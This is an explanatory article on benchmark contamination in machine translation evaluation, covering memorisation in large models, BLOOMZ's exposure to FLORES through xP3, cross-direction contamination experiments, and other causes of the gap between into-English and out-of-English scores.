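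If the effect depends on the copies' share of the training data, the doses in Kocyigit and colleagues' experiment were very large. One hundred copies in 325 billion tokens is the same share as about 4,600 copies in the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. An ordinary Wikinews report or Wikivoyage guide is unlikely to be in the data that often.

It isn't clear which of the two trends is stronger when models and data grow together. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) tested this on much smaller models and other kinds of benchmark. The effect of contamination grew with the number of parameters and shrank with the number of training tokens. When both grew in proportion, there was no clear trend, and a single copy could still raise accuracy by as much as 3 percentage points.

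### Memorisation in very large models

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports the most worrying figures. It took already trained Llama models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, trained them further on long English Wikipedia articles, and then tested whether each model could write the last 50 tokens of an article's text exactly when given the beginning. After six passes, models with up to 13 billion parameters had memorised less than 1% of the articles. The two 70B models had memorised 47% and 67%, up from about 5% after a single pass.

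The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, could complete over 10% of a control group of articles that the researchers hadn't trained it on. It must have memorised them when Meta first trained it. No smaller model in the family did this much, so an experiment on 8B models could easily miss an effect that occurs in models fifty times the size.

Books provide more evidence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B has memorised very large parts of some novels. The researchers reconstructed one highly memorised book by giving a model a single opening passage and letting it continue.

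These are unusually favourable cases for memorisation. The famous novels and many Wikipedia articles presumably appear in the training data many times. In the further-training experiment, the researchers tested the 70B models shortly after training them on the articles, before they could forget them. Above all, the researchers prompted the models with the original English.

Suppose the prompt made no difference, and a model that would normally score 40 BLEU recited 5% of the references perfectly, the rate for 70B models after one pass. By a rough calculation, its score would rise by 3 points, or 5% of the 60 points between 40 and 100. At 10%, the rate for the 405B model's control articles, it would rise by 6. That could change the order of two similar models in a ranking, but it wouldn't make a poor translator score like a good one. The true gain should be lower, because a translation test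 doesn't give the model any of the English text.

### A foreign sentence as the prompt

How much lower depends on how well a translation can replace the original. Carlini and colleagues found that models rely on the original wording. Their 6B model could complete 33% of the sampled passages when it had 50 tokens of the preceding text and 65% when it had 450, but in an into-English test it would start with no English text.

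Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, tested directly whether models can recall English text from a translation. They took passages from 20 English novels and had a program translate them into six languages, such as Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published version of the books. Then they gave the passages to GPT-4o and other models. In one task, the model had to name the book and its author. In another, it had to fill in a character's name that the researchers had hidden. These are GPT-4o's results:

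| Passage | Named book and author | Filled in hidden name |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 92.3% | 38.6% |
| Published translation | 83.4% | 19.7% |
| New machine translation | 69.4% | 6.3% |

So GPT-4o usually recognised a famous book in a language it had never read it in, but it could rarely recover a particular missing word, and a high BLEU score depends on particular words. The 6.3% may be a little low because the machine translations weren't perfect. But these were well-known novels, and a travel guide to a small town would presumably be much harder to recognise.

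This ability also grows with model size. On the English originals, Llama 3.1 8B filled in 8.5% of the names and Llama 3.1 405B filled in 33.1%. The largest models of 2026 may well do better than GPT-4o did.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that models struggle to recall memorised answers when the question takes an unfamiliar form. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models, with at most 344 million parameters, on up to 3,162 copies of a set of competition mathematics problems and their solutions. The models hardly improved with 10 copies or fewer, but their scores rose sharply at around 100. The improvement disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems and kept the same numbers. Wei and colleagues saw something similar in WinoGrande, a test in which the model completes a sentence. Models trained on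 the items as multiple-choice questions did no better on them when they appeared as fill-in-the-blank questions, and did worse the more copies they had seen.

In both experiments the model had seen the question in some form, whereas a model that has read only an English web page has never seen the German question.

### Two tests on ancient texts

A study of translation from Egyptian hieroglyphs into German seems to point the other way. In *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation*, Toutou, Harb and Basta (2026) found that 16 of the 50 reference translations in a test were also in the training data. The five models they tested scored 60 to 84 BLEU on those 16 items and 31 to 39 on the others. For 10 of the 16, the training data paired the same German sentence at least once with a completely different inscription. Toutou and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised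 the German independently of the hieroglyphs.

This is weak evidence about the effect of reading web pages, though. These small models had trained specifically on about 18,700 translation pairs, so they had seen all of those German sentences as answers to a translation task. The hieroglyphs of the 16 items also overlapped heavily, on average, with the training data, which makes many of the items closer to paired exposure. And 13 of the 16 were short medical formulas such as *Werde gekocht* ("to be boiled"), which occurs 87 times in the training data. Such formulas are easier to translate than longer sentences, so the comparison has the same weakness as GPT-3's clean subsets.

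*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen. One work has two published English translations, which the models may have read. The other, a collection of drug recipes, has none. Specialists graded the translations for accuracy without comparing them with a reference. The average was 95.2 out of 100 for the first work and 79.9 for the second.

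Nearly all of this large gap in favor of the text with published translations came from two recipe passages full of rare drug names, which the models translated very badly. Scores on the other recipe passages were within 4 points of those for the first work. The recipes are also more technical, so even that small gap may have little to do with what the models had read.

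## What happens when a model has also trained on the translations?

The best-documented model to have trained on the FLORES translations as well as the English text is BLOOMZ.

### How FLORES got into BLOOMZ's training data

BLOOM is an open multilingual model from 2022 with up to 176 billion parameters, pretrained on text in 46 languages. Its developers made BLOOMZ by training BLOOM further on requests paired with correct responses, a step called instruction tuning. The requests came from xP3, a collection that *BLOOM* (2022) describes as prompts for 83 datasets, covering 46 languages and 16 tasks.

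BLOOMZ was finetuned on xP3, a collection of tasks that includes translation examples from FLORES-200. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) explains that some African languages, such as Twi, are in xP3 only through these examples. The developers mainly tested BLOOMZ on other skills, such as completing sentences, so training on FLORES did little harm to their own results, but it became a problem when other researchers later tested BLOOMZ on FLORES.

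In one example, the model receives "Translate to English: Je t'aime." and the correct response is "I love you." Training adjusts the weights only to make the response more probable. This is paired exposure in a form very close to an actual translation test. It also came after pretraining, so the model had little opportunity to forget it.

FLORES is multiway parallel, which can greatly increase the exposure. If xP3 had included every pair of its 46 languages, each English sentence would have been the correct response to 45 different requests. The actual number depends on which directions the developers included.

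### BLOOMZ's scores on FLORES

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ and several other models on translation between English and 101 other languages. They used the first 100 sentences of the FLORES-101 test set in each direction and put eight example translations in the prompt. These are some of the spBLEU scores, with those of a small version of NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation model, for comparison:

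| Language | Among xP3's 46? | BLOOMZ into English | NLLB into English | BLOOMZ out of English | NLLB out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | Yes | 51.8 | 36.6 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| Swahili | Yes | 67.2 | 47.6 | 38.7 | 40.4 |
| Xhosa | Yes | 35.1 | 39.7 | 1.5 | 28.7 |
| Italian | No | 48.3 | 38.7 | 13.7 | 36.0 |
| German | No | 46.8 | 44.8 | 10.6 | 40.2 |
| Thai | No | 4.2 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 22.3 |

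BLOOMZ beat NLLB by 15 points when translating from Tamil into English and by 24 points from English into Tamil. ChatGPT scored only 16.1 and 9.9, respectively. An evaluator who tested only translation from English would have seen only the more inflated of BLOOMZ's two Tamil scores.

The Italian scores are stranger because BLOOMZ's developers didn't deliberately train it on Italian, and it translates into Italian very badly. Yet it translated from Italian into English about 10 points better than NLLB and 11 points better than ChatGPT. Most language models translate better into English than out of it, but that doesn't explain why a 7B model beat every other system in the comparison. A likelier explanation is that BLOOMZ had learned the English references as responses to requests in other languages and understood enough Italian, perhaps through French and Spanish, to produce the right reference.

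BLOOMZ apparently couldn't do this from Thai. Thai made up about 0.006% of the pretraining text its developers sampled, which was evidently too little for the model to understand the test sentences. Kocyigit and colleagues' models failed in the same way on Wolof, even after training on the answers 100 times.

### A test on new text

To check whether BLOOMZ's scores were inflated, Zhu and colleagues first took 30 English sentences from recent news and had experts translate them into Chinese and German. BLOOMZ did much worse on these than on FLORES. Two other models, XGLM and OPT, scored about the same on both sets. ChatGPT also scored much lower in English→German, but 30 sentences are too few to conclude much about a single direction.

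For the published version of the study, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed BLOOMZ from their FLORES results and built a larger test, NEWS2023. It consists of 1,000 English sentences in news from August to October 2023, which experts translated into Chinese. BLOOMZ's performance again fell sharply, while the other models' scores held steady.

This is convincing because the other models' scores held steady. If BLOOMZ had scored lower only because news sentences are harder to translate than FLORES sentences, the other models' scores should have dropped too. NEWS2023 covers only Chinese, though, so it can't show how much BLOOMZ's score for translating from Italian or Swahili was inflated.

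### Fifteen languages in every direction

Tan and colleagues looked more closely at where the inflation occurs. They had BLOOMZ translate the 997 FLORES dev sentences in all 210 directions between 15 languages. As a control, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size with no reported training on FLORES.

They plotted the scores as heatmaps, grids in which each row is a source language, each column is a target language, and the colour of each cell shows the score. BLOOMZ's BLEU scores depended mainly on the column:

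| Target language | BLOOMZ's BLEU from most other languages |
|---|---|
| English, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Tamil, Malayalam, Odia | 40–90 |
| Spanish, Assamese | Up to 50 |
| Bambara, Ewe, Fon, Kikuyu, Maori | About 0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that memorised target text inflates BLOOMZ's scores. The model scored close to zero when translating from any language into Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu, but had middling scores when translating from these three. If familiarity with the source sentences had caused the high scores, BLOOMZ would have scored well from a familiar source language into every target language.

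The columns alone wouldn't prove this, because a model that writes fluent French and no Fon would have a bright column for French and a dark one for Fon even if it hadn't trained on the translations. But BLOOMZ's scores are too high for that explanation. Llama, by comparison, reached 30 to 40 BLEU in only a few languages or directions.

Llama scored 0.8 or more on COMET, the metric that estimates meaning, in directions where its BLEU was only slightly above 15. BLOOMZ reached 0.8 only where its BLEU was 35 or more. So BLOOMZ's wording matched the references far more closely than expected from its COMET scores.

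To rule out the possibility that BLOOMZ is simply very good at these languages, Tan and colleagues tested it on two other datasets, PMIndia and Mann-ki-Baat. These are its BLEU scores for translation from English:

| Test set | Malayalam | Odia | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 75.4 | 69.2 | 87.6 |
| PMIndia | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Mann-ki-Baat | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Almost all of the FLORES scores in these three directions therefore look like inflation. The other scores are so low that something besides poor translation, such as output in the wrong language, may have contributed. But no ordinary difference in difficulty could explain a gap of 87 points.

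BLOOMZ's Tamil scores were implausibly high on both the dev sentences, which Tan and colleagues used, and the test sentences, which Zhu and colleagues used. The model had therefore probably trained on both public splits.

It isn't clear why BLOOMZ scored near zero when translating into Bambara, even though xP3 includes it. The developers may have used the Bambara sentences mostly as source text, or BLOOMZ may have been too weak in Bambara to memorise whole sentences.

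BLOOMZ hadn't trained on Ewe or Maori, yet it scored above 10 BLEU, higher than Llama, when translating from them into a few target languages. The effect is small, but it can't come from memorising Ewe or Maori sentence pairs.

### Does the model need the exact source sentence?

A model might recall a memorised translation only when given the exact source sentence it trained on. Tan and colleagues tested this by changing the source sentences and checking whether BLOOMZ still produced the memorised Tamil references. They chose Tamil because BLOOMZ had memorised its references most thoroughly.

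They made some of the new sources by back-translation. To get a new French source, for example, they had Llama translate the Portuguese version of a FLORES sentence into French. The result should mean the same as the original French sentence but differ in wording. They also had Llama translate from Assamese, which it translates less well, and from Bambara, which it can barely translate.

BLOOMZ still scored above 60 BLEU when translating into Tamil from English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Chinese sources made from Portuguese. With sources made from Assamese, it scored 45 to 50. The sources made from Bambara were mostly nonsense, and BLOOMZ recalled very little from them.

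BLOOMZ also recalled some references from very bad source sentences. Llama's Odia, Malayalam and Kikuyu versions of the Portuguese and Assamese sentences shared almost no wording with the original FLORES sentences, but BLOOMZ still scored 20 to 60 BLEU when translating them into Tamil.

Tan and colleagues also asked Llama to paraphrase the original sources. In Vietnamese, the results were:

| Vietnamese source | BLEU against the original source | BLOOMZ's BLEU into Tamil |
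|---|---|---|
| Back-translated from Portuguese | 30.8 | 79.4 |
| Paraphrased | 62.6 | 62.2 |

BLOOMZ recalled less from the paraphrases than from the back-translated sources, even though the paraphrases kept twice as much of the original wording. Tan and colleagues found that back-translated sources did better in all five languages they compared, but they don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a translator has to keep every detail of a sentence, while someone paraphrasing it may leave some out or make them vaguer. If so, recall depends more on the source's content than on its wording, which would also explain why an Italian sentence can lead a model to recall a memorised English one.

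### Replacing the names

When Tan and colleagues read through the back-translations, they noticed that even very bad ones often kept names and numbers. In one, a sentence about a player's 60th goal of the season had become gibberish, but it still contained the number 60 and the word "season". They suspected that details like these were triggering the recall.

They tested this on the roughly 640 FLORES sentences that contain named entities, counting dates and numbers as entities. They used another language model, Aya, to create replacements. For example, a Brazilian footballer became an Argentine, and the physician Raymond Damadian became Elon Musk. Then they had BLOOMZ and Llama translate the altered sentences between six widely spoken languages and scored the output against the original references.

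| | One entity replaced | All entities replaced |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | −5 to −10 BLEU | −10 to −20 BLEU |
| Llama | about −5 | about −10, up to −15 in some directions |

Tan and colleagues recommend replacing names in the source sentences to detect memorisation, because BLOOMZ's scores fell consistently when they did this. But the scores of Llama, the uncontaminated control, fell too, because of how the translations are scored. A correct translation of the altered sentence has "Argentine" where the reference has "Brazilian", so it loses BLEU points. Replacing a few names can easily lower the score by 10 points.

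BLOOMZ's drop is also hard to interpret. If it had reproduced the memorised reference regardless of the new names, its score wouldn't have fallen. A fall could mean that the new names kept it from recalling the sentence, or that it reproduced the sentence with the new names in it. BLOOMZ also started from much higher scores, so a loss of 10 to 20 points may be no larger in proportion than Llama's. Changing the names in the reference as well, as Chen and colleagues did, would remove the penalty for correct translations.

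Names can't fully explain what triggers recall either. The sentence about the 60th goal was back-translated from Bambara, and BLOOMZ reproduced very little memorized text when given such sources, even though some of them kept names or numbers.

### Contaminating Llama on purpose

BLOOMZ provides limited evidence on whether contamination spreads to translation directions a model hasn't trained on, because Tan and colleagues didn't establish which directions its training had covered. To control this, they trained Llama on FLORES sentences in both directions between English and ten other languages, including German, Japanese, Tamil and Xhosa, until it had memorised them as thoroughly as BLOOMZ had.

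This training covered 20 directions, all into or from English. The 11 languages have 110 directions between them, so Llama had never trained on the other 90, such as German→Tamil. Its scores still rose in most of those 90, by up to 16 BLEU. Tan and colleagues call this cross-direction contamination. The model learned the Tamil sentences as translations of English ones, then produced them when the source was German.

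The exceptions were mostly translations into Vietnamese and Swahili, where scores fell for most source languages. As sources, these two languages worked about as well as the others. Xhosa also worked as a source but had low scores as a target. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' figures, BLOOMZ scored 35.1 from Xhosa into English and 1.5 from English into Xhosa.

In the directions that Llama had trained on, the gains into English were larger than those out of English, probably in large part because of the experiment's design. Each English sentence was the correct answer when translating from ten languages, while each German sentence was the correct answer when translating from only one. Tan and colleagues made three passes over the data, so if every direction had the same number of examples, Llama trained on each English answer 30 times and on each German answer three times. Any training set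 that pairs the languages of a multiway parallel benchmark mainly with English will have the same imbalance. If a model has trained on such data, the usual suspicion of into-English scores is justified.

COMET scores fell in every direction except those into Maori and Xhosa, where they were already so low that they could hardly get worse. Tan and colleagues suggest that Llama reproduced some reference translations exactly and translated the other sentences worse than before. That would raise the overall BLEU score, because exact matches add so much to it, but lower the average quality of the translations. The drop in COMET scores also makes it unlikely that BLEU rose because Llama had learned to translate better, although a second, unseen test set would have been a better check.

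These experiments used only 7B and 8B models, and Tan and colleagues caution that training a finished model on the test may not have the same effect as including the same text in the pretraining data.

### Why English text alone has so little effect

These results seem to contradict those of Kocyigit and colleagues. Tan and colleagues attribute the inflation to memorised target text, which for translation into English is the English text. Yet Kocyigit and colleagues' 8B model gained less than one BLEU point into English from training on 100 copies of the English text alone.

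The difference lies in how the model learned the target sentence. A model trained on an English web page sees only that sentence, whereas BLOOMZ and the contaminated Llama learned to produce it in response to a translation request like the one in the test. What a model can recite therefore depends on the target it has memorised, and training on translation pairs teaches it to recall that target from the source sentence.

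It is still surprising that this also works from a source language that wasn't in the pairs. This is probably because multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways across languages, so a German source can lead to the Tamil sentence that the model learned as a translation of the English one. Tan and colleagues didn't look inside the models to check this explanation, but it fits BLOOMZ's good scores from Italian and its failure on Thai, a language it could hardly read.

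An evaluator needs to know whether the model trained on the benchmark's sentence pairs, even when testing languages that weren't in those pairs. A developer who trained a model on English-Hindi pairs from FLORES could raise its Italian-to-English score without using any Italian FLORES text.

### How leaked items raise the score of a whole test

Toutou and colleagues' hieroglyphic models also produced memorised translations when given unfamiliar source texts. The clearest case is *Werde fein zerrieben* ("to be finely ground"), whose hieroglyphs in the test had nothing in common with any source text in the training data. Like BLOOMZ, these models had trained on sentence pairs, but they were much smaller and the phrases were formulaic.

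Toutou and colleagues tried to undo the contamination in one model by removing every training sentence that came from the same documents as the test. These sentences made up 28.4% of the training data. The model's score on the 16 leaked items fell only from 77.9 to 73.3, which they attribute to eight of the 16 answers still appearing in other training documents. But they continued training a model that had already memorised the answers instead of starting again, so the small drop may just mean that the model hadn't forgotten them.

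The study also provides a worked example of how a few leaked items affect the score of a whole test. Toutou and colleagues took one model's actual translations and drew random test sets from them, with different proportions of leaked items:

| Share of leaked items | BLEU |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40.2 |
| 32% (as in the real test) | 46.5 |
| 50% | 52.0 |
| 100% | 77.9 |

With about a third of the items leaked, the score rises by 6 points to 46.5. A weighted average of 40.2 and 77.9 would be higher, at about 52, but BLEU pools its counts over the whole test, so long sentences count for more, and the leaked answers were shorter (4.1 words on average, compared with 5.8). The effect is strongest for four-word sequences, because a four-word sentence contains only one of them, while a six-word sentence contains three.

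FLORES sentences are longer and more alike in length, so the increase there should be closer to what a weighted average of the clean and leaked scores predicts. A model that scores 40 on clean sentences and 78 on leaked ones would gain nearly 4 points if a tenth of the test had leaked. That is enough to change a ranking, but much harder to notice than BLOOMZ's score of 87 BLEU in Tamil.

Toutou and colleagues began investigating because earlier researchers had reported 61.5 BLEU for hieroglyphs into German, but the model those researchers released scored only 37.0. On the curve above, a score of 61.5 would require more than two thirds of the test to have leaked, about twice the share that Toutou and colleagues found. Leaked items in the public test therefore can't explain the whole difference. Toutou and colleagues didn't have the original model and its test files, so they couldn't determine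 what else contributed.

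## Why else do scores into and out of English differ?

Tan and colleagues could tell that BLOOMZ had memorised translations because its wording was far closer to the references than the quality of its translations could explain. A gap between the two directions is much weaker evidence of contamination. Most language models score higher into English than out of it, even on test sets whose English text never came from a web page. Causes other than contamination can produce gaps of ten points or more, far more than Kocyigit and colleagues' models gained from English text alone.

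### Models write English better than most languages

Most language models train on far more English than anything else, so they write it better. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 with GPT-4, the strongest language model in their comparison. These are average spBLEU scores on FLORES for four Dravidian languages, the South Indian family that includes Tamil:

| System | Into English | Out of English |
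|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.1 | 18.6 |
| NLLB | 39.1 | 37.3 |
| Google Translate | 43.2 | 44.2 |

Google Translate did about equally well in both directions on the same sentences, so neither the sentences nor the metric can explain GPT-4's gap of 14.5 points. GPT-4 was 10 points behind Google when translating into English and almost 26 points behind when translating out of it. Memorised English pages don't explain the gap either, because they don't contain the French answers, yet GPT-4 scored 30.6 from these languages into French and 14.5 from French into them.

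A newer benchmark avoids web text altogether. Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues (2025), in *BOUQuET*, describe how linguists wrote its sentences by hand in seven languages, including Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish, and supplied the English versions themselves. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, used a version extended to 275 languages. These are the scores of GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words:

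| Resources available in the other language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| High | 64.6 | 63.6 |
| Medium | 49.9 | 43.7 |
| Low | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Very low | 25.4 | 16.0 |

The gap grows from 1 point to more than 9 as resources become scarcer. Memorised references would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a model can recall an answer only if it understands the source, as the tests on Wolof showed.

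Averaged over all languages, Llama 3 70B scored 9.4 points higher into English than out of it on BOUQuET, and 12.7 points higher on FLORES+. The gap for NLLB, which only translates, grew even more, from 6.6 to 11.2. The larger gaps on FLORES+ are therefore more likely to come from the different languages and kinds of text in the two benchmarks than from contamination.

Alastruey and colleagues also had models translate the Bible from English into 1,560 languages. Outside the 300 to 400 languages with the best results, every model except the researchers' own produced output that was close to random. They conclude that models can often interpret languages they can't reliably write.

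The same gap appears between German and Romansh, a small Swiss language with six written varieties. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 48.3 BLEU from Romansh into German but 22.7 in the other direction. Part of the problem was choosing the right variety. When prompted for Sutsilvan, which has very few speakers, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced output that scored 10.0 against the Sutsilvan reference and 27.2 against the one in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety that government offices use. The model had evidently interpreted the German correctly but produced the wrong variety of Romansh.

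Vamvas and colleagues offer three explanations, which they call speculative. Knowing related languages may help a model more with reading than with writing. Smaller languages may also have less standardised spelling and wording, so a translation can differ from the reference in more ways. Finally, tokenizers may split text in these languages into more pieces, which gives errors more chances to build up.

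Other recent results are consistent with this. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports 38.6 BLEU from Kokborok, a language of northeast India, into English and 15.3 in the other direction. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), systems generally scored higher from Esperanto into English, Spanish and Catalan than the other way round. The gap also appears with large languages such as Chinese. *DiscoX* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scored 34.8 points higher from Chinese into English than in the other direction. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that text written by models reads more like a translation in other languages than in English.

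In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) deliberately used public test data that the models might have trained on. Most models still did noticeably worse on pairs such as Khmer→English and English→Tamil. Nearly all the models translated worse when the languages used only a small share of the model's token vocabulary. Possible contamination was evidently not enough to make up for the models' weakness in these languages.

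Sometimes a model answers in the wrong language. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) tested Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on FLORES with a prompt that named both languages in English. Over 99% of the output was in the right language when translating into English, but only 69% was when translating out of it. Naming each language in that language ("Français" instead of "French") raised the average chrF out of English from 31 to 45. With five example translations in the prompt, the problem almost disappeared. A poor prompt can therefore create a large gap between directions.

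### BLEU scores in different languages aren't comparable

Two equally good translations can get different BLEU scores in different languages, because BLEU counts words and languages pack different amounts of meaning into a word. In Turkish, *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". Suppose a translator makes the same mistake in both languages and writes "house" instead of "houses":

| | English | Turkish |
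|---|---|---|
| Reference | The children returned from our houses in the evening | Çocuklar akşam evlerimizden döndü |
| Output | The children returned from our house in the evening | Çocuklar akşam evimizden döndü |
| Single words matched | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Two-word sequences | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| Three-word sequences | 4 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| Four-word sequences | 2 of 6 | 0 of 1 |
| BLEU | 60 | 0 |

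Over a whole test, the Turkish score wouldn't be zero, but this kind of mistake would still cost more in Turkish than in English.

In *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (2020), Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real difficulty. They trained a separate model for each direction between English and 20 other languages, using about 190,000 sentences from the European Parliament that were available in all 21. Every model therefore learned from the same content, with no extra English text from the web. The models still averaged 43.5 BLEU into English and 38.7 out of it.

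They then compared the directions with a measure called cross-mutual information (XMI), which is the amount of uncertainty about the target sentence that disappears once the model has the source sentence:

XMI(source→target) = H(target) − H(target | source)

H(target) is the average number of bits a language model needs to predict the target sentence by itself, and H(target | source) is the number a translation model needs when it also has the source. The averages were:

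| | Target alone | Target given source | XMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Out of English | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |

Measured by XMI, the models conveyed slightly more information when translating out of English, despite lower BLEU scores. For Finnish, translation into English had a BLEU score of 38.2 and an XMI of 92.1 bits, while translation out of English had a BLEU score of 30.5 and an XMI of 98.0 bits.

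The paper's title slightly overstates the result, though. The remaining uncertainty was almost the same in both directions, and XMI was higher out of English mainly because the other languages were harder to predict in the first place. A more cautious conclusion is that the two directions were about equally hard. If so, a gap of nearly five BLEU points can arise without contamination or extra practice in English.

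Switching to a learned metric doesn't fully solve this. Alastruey and colleagues warn that automatic metrics are generally not meant for comparing target languages and may give higher scores for the same quality when the target isn't English. Comparing two systems in the same direction, as with GPT-4 and Google Translate above, avoids the problem.

### When the source is already a translation

In a FLORES test into English, the source text is a translation from English, whereas people who use translation software usually want to read text originally written in the other language. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text, and it keeps some features of the language it came from. A Tamil sentence translated from English may therefore be easier to put into English than one originally written in Tamil.

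*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) raised this issue with a claim that a Microsoft system had matched human translators from Chinese into English. Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019), Graham, Haddow and Koehn split Microsoft's human ratings by original language. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 67.1 out of 100 and the best machine translation 64.8. On sentences translated from English, the human translation scored 70.0 and the best machine translation 73.8. The machine was ahead only when its input was already a translation, although each half had only about 90 different sentences.

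Two larger studies used results from WMT, whose test sets then drew about half their sentences from each language. Zhang and Toral (2019), in *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets*, examined the best system in each of 17 directions from 2016 to 2018. Graham and colleagues averaged over all the systems from 2017 and 2018. Both used scores from 0 to 100 that human judges had given. Here is how much higher the systems scored on translated sources than on original ones:

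| Direction | Best system, 2017 (Zhang and Toral) | Best system, 2018 (Zhang and Toral) | All systems, 2017–18 (Graham and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German→English | 4.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Russian→English | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Turkish→English | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| English→German | 9.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| English→Russian | 11.6 | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| English→Turkish | 25.2 | 9.6 | 11.4 |

Translated sources raised the human scores in almost every direction that Graham and colleagues studied. Across all directions, the average increase was between 1.7 and 7.7 points into English and between 6.2 and 18.0 points out of English.

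The two studies differ more on how much this matters. Zhang and Toral stress that it changes rankings. One Russian→English system from 2016 rose from fifth place to a tie for first when they counted only sentences originally in Russian. Graham and colleagues found that human judges mostly ranked the systems similarly on both halves, and took this as support for the conclusions of past competitions. They still recommended leaving translated sources out of future tests.

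Much of this disagreement seems to be about systems that were nearly tied. For German→English in 2017, Zhang and Toral compared the ranking on the whole test with the ranking on only the text originally written in German. The correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.35 when every change of place counted, but 0.94 when they treated systems with no significant difference between them as equal.

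The effect on BLEU is less consistent. Graham and colleagues found that BLEU was 10.0 points higher on translated sources for German→English but 6.3 points lower for English→German. In both cases the higher score was on sentences first written in English, so those sentences may have been easier. Details missing from the source, like "to traffic" in the bridge example, can also lower BLEU. BLEU rankings were less stable than human ones. For Turkish→English in 2018, the correlation between systems' scores on the two halves was 0.70 for human judges and 0.11 for BLEU.

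So translated sources probably make FLORES easier to translate into English, but they won't necessarily raise the BLEU score. The effect may be smaller for current models, because Zhang and Toral found that better systems benefited less. It may also vary between models. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) found that translating chatbot prompts into another language and back usually helped one model, Aya Expanse, in comparisons with a rival.

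### Learning to translate from the web

Some of the text that improves into-English scores is ordinary bilingual material, such as a hotel's website with the same page in French and English. A model that trains on many such pages learns to translate. Briakou and colleagues searched PaLM's training data for sentences that appeared in the same document as their translations. They found more than 30 million pairs between English and 44 other languages, in 0.34% of the documents or parts of documents they examined.

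To check the quality of these pairs, they trained an ordinary translation model on 3.3 million of the French-English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU on FLORES, compared with 38.1 for a model trained on the same amount of standard WMT data.

They then trained small versions of PaLM with and without the documents that contained translations, which made up only 0.5% of the training examples. These are the BLEU scores into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without example translations in the prompt:

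| Model | All data | Translations removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 |

The smaller model lost more than half its score. The larger one lost less than 2 points here and 3 points when the prompt included examples, so it could apparently learn more from weaker hints. Even an 8B model trained almost entirely on English scored 17.3, although it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. This helps explain the gap between directions, because a model can partly work out French from its resemblance to English but can't write good French unless it has seen a lot of it.

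These translations count as contamination only if they include the test sentences. A model trained on a hotel's bilingual website learns words and phrases it can use on any French text. A model trained on a FLORES sentence next to its French translation may learn a little French too, but it can also recall the answer to that test item, which doesn't help it translate new sentences.

In practice, contamination can be hard to distinguish from ordinary translated text. Someone might have translated a Wikinews report into French before Facebook chose its sentences for FLORES. A page with both versions would be contamination even though nobody copied it from the benchmark. Briakou and colleagues removed every translation they could detect in their training data and tested their models on FLORES. If the data contained any FLORES pairs, a little of the drop in scores could have come from removing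 contamination that had inflated them.

### What a test into English measures

An evaluator who drops the into-English tests loses the more direct measure of how well a model understands the other language. A score for translating English into Tamil depends on how well the model understands English, which most models do, and on how well it writes Tamil. A model with a low score might still be able to translate a Tamil letter into English. GPT-4o's low score from German into Romansh, for example, did not indicate how well it could translate out of Romansh.

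Alastruey and colleagues had models translate Bible sentences into English, and estimated how many languages each model could translate from while conveying the core meaning of most sentences. Their 8B model could do this for 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB. These counts may be too high, because English Bibles are all over the web and the models have probably memorised many verses. But a test of translation out of English would have missed much of this ability. For example, another of their models, OMT-NLLB, could do this for 416 languages but can write only about 250.

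## How can an outsider tell whether a model has seen the test?

Developers seldom report whether a model has trained on a benchmark. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) checked the published documentation of 23 recent models and found contamination results for only three. For the rest, outsiders have to infer contamination from how the models behave.

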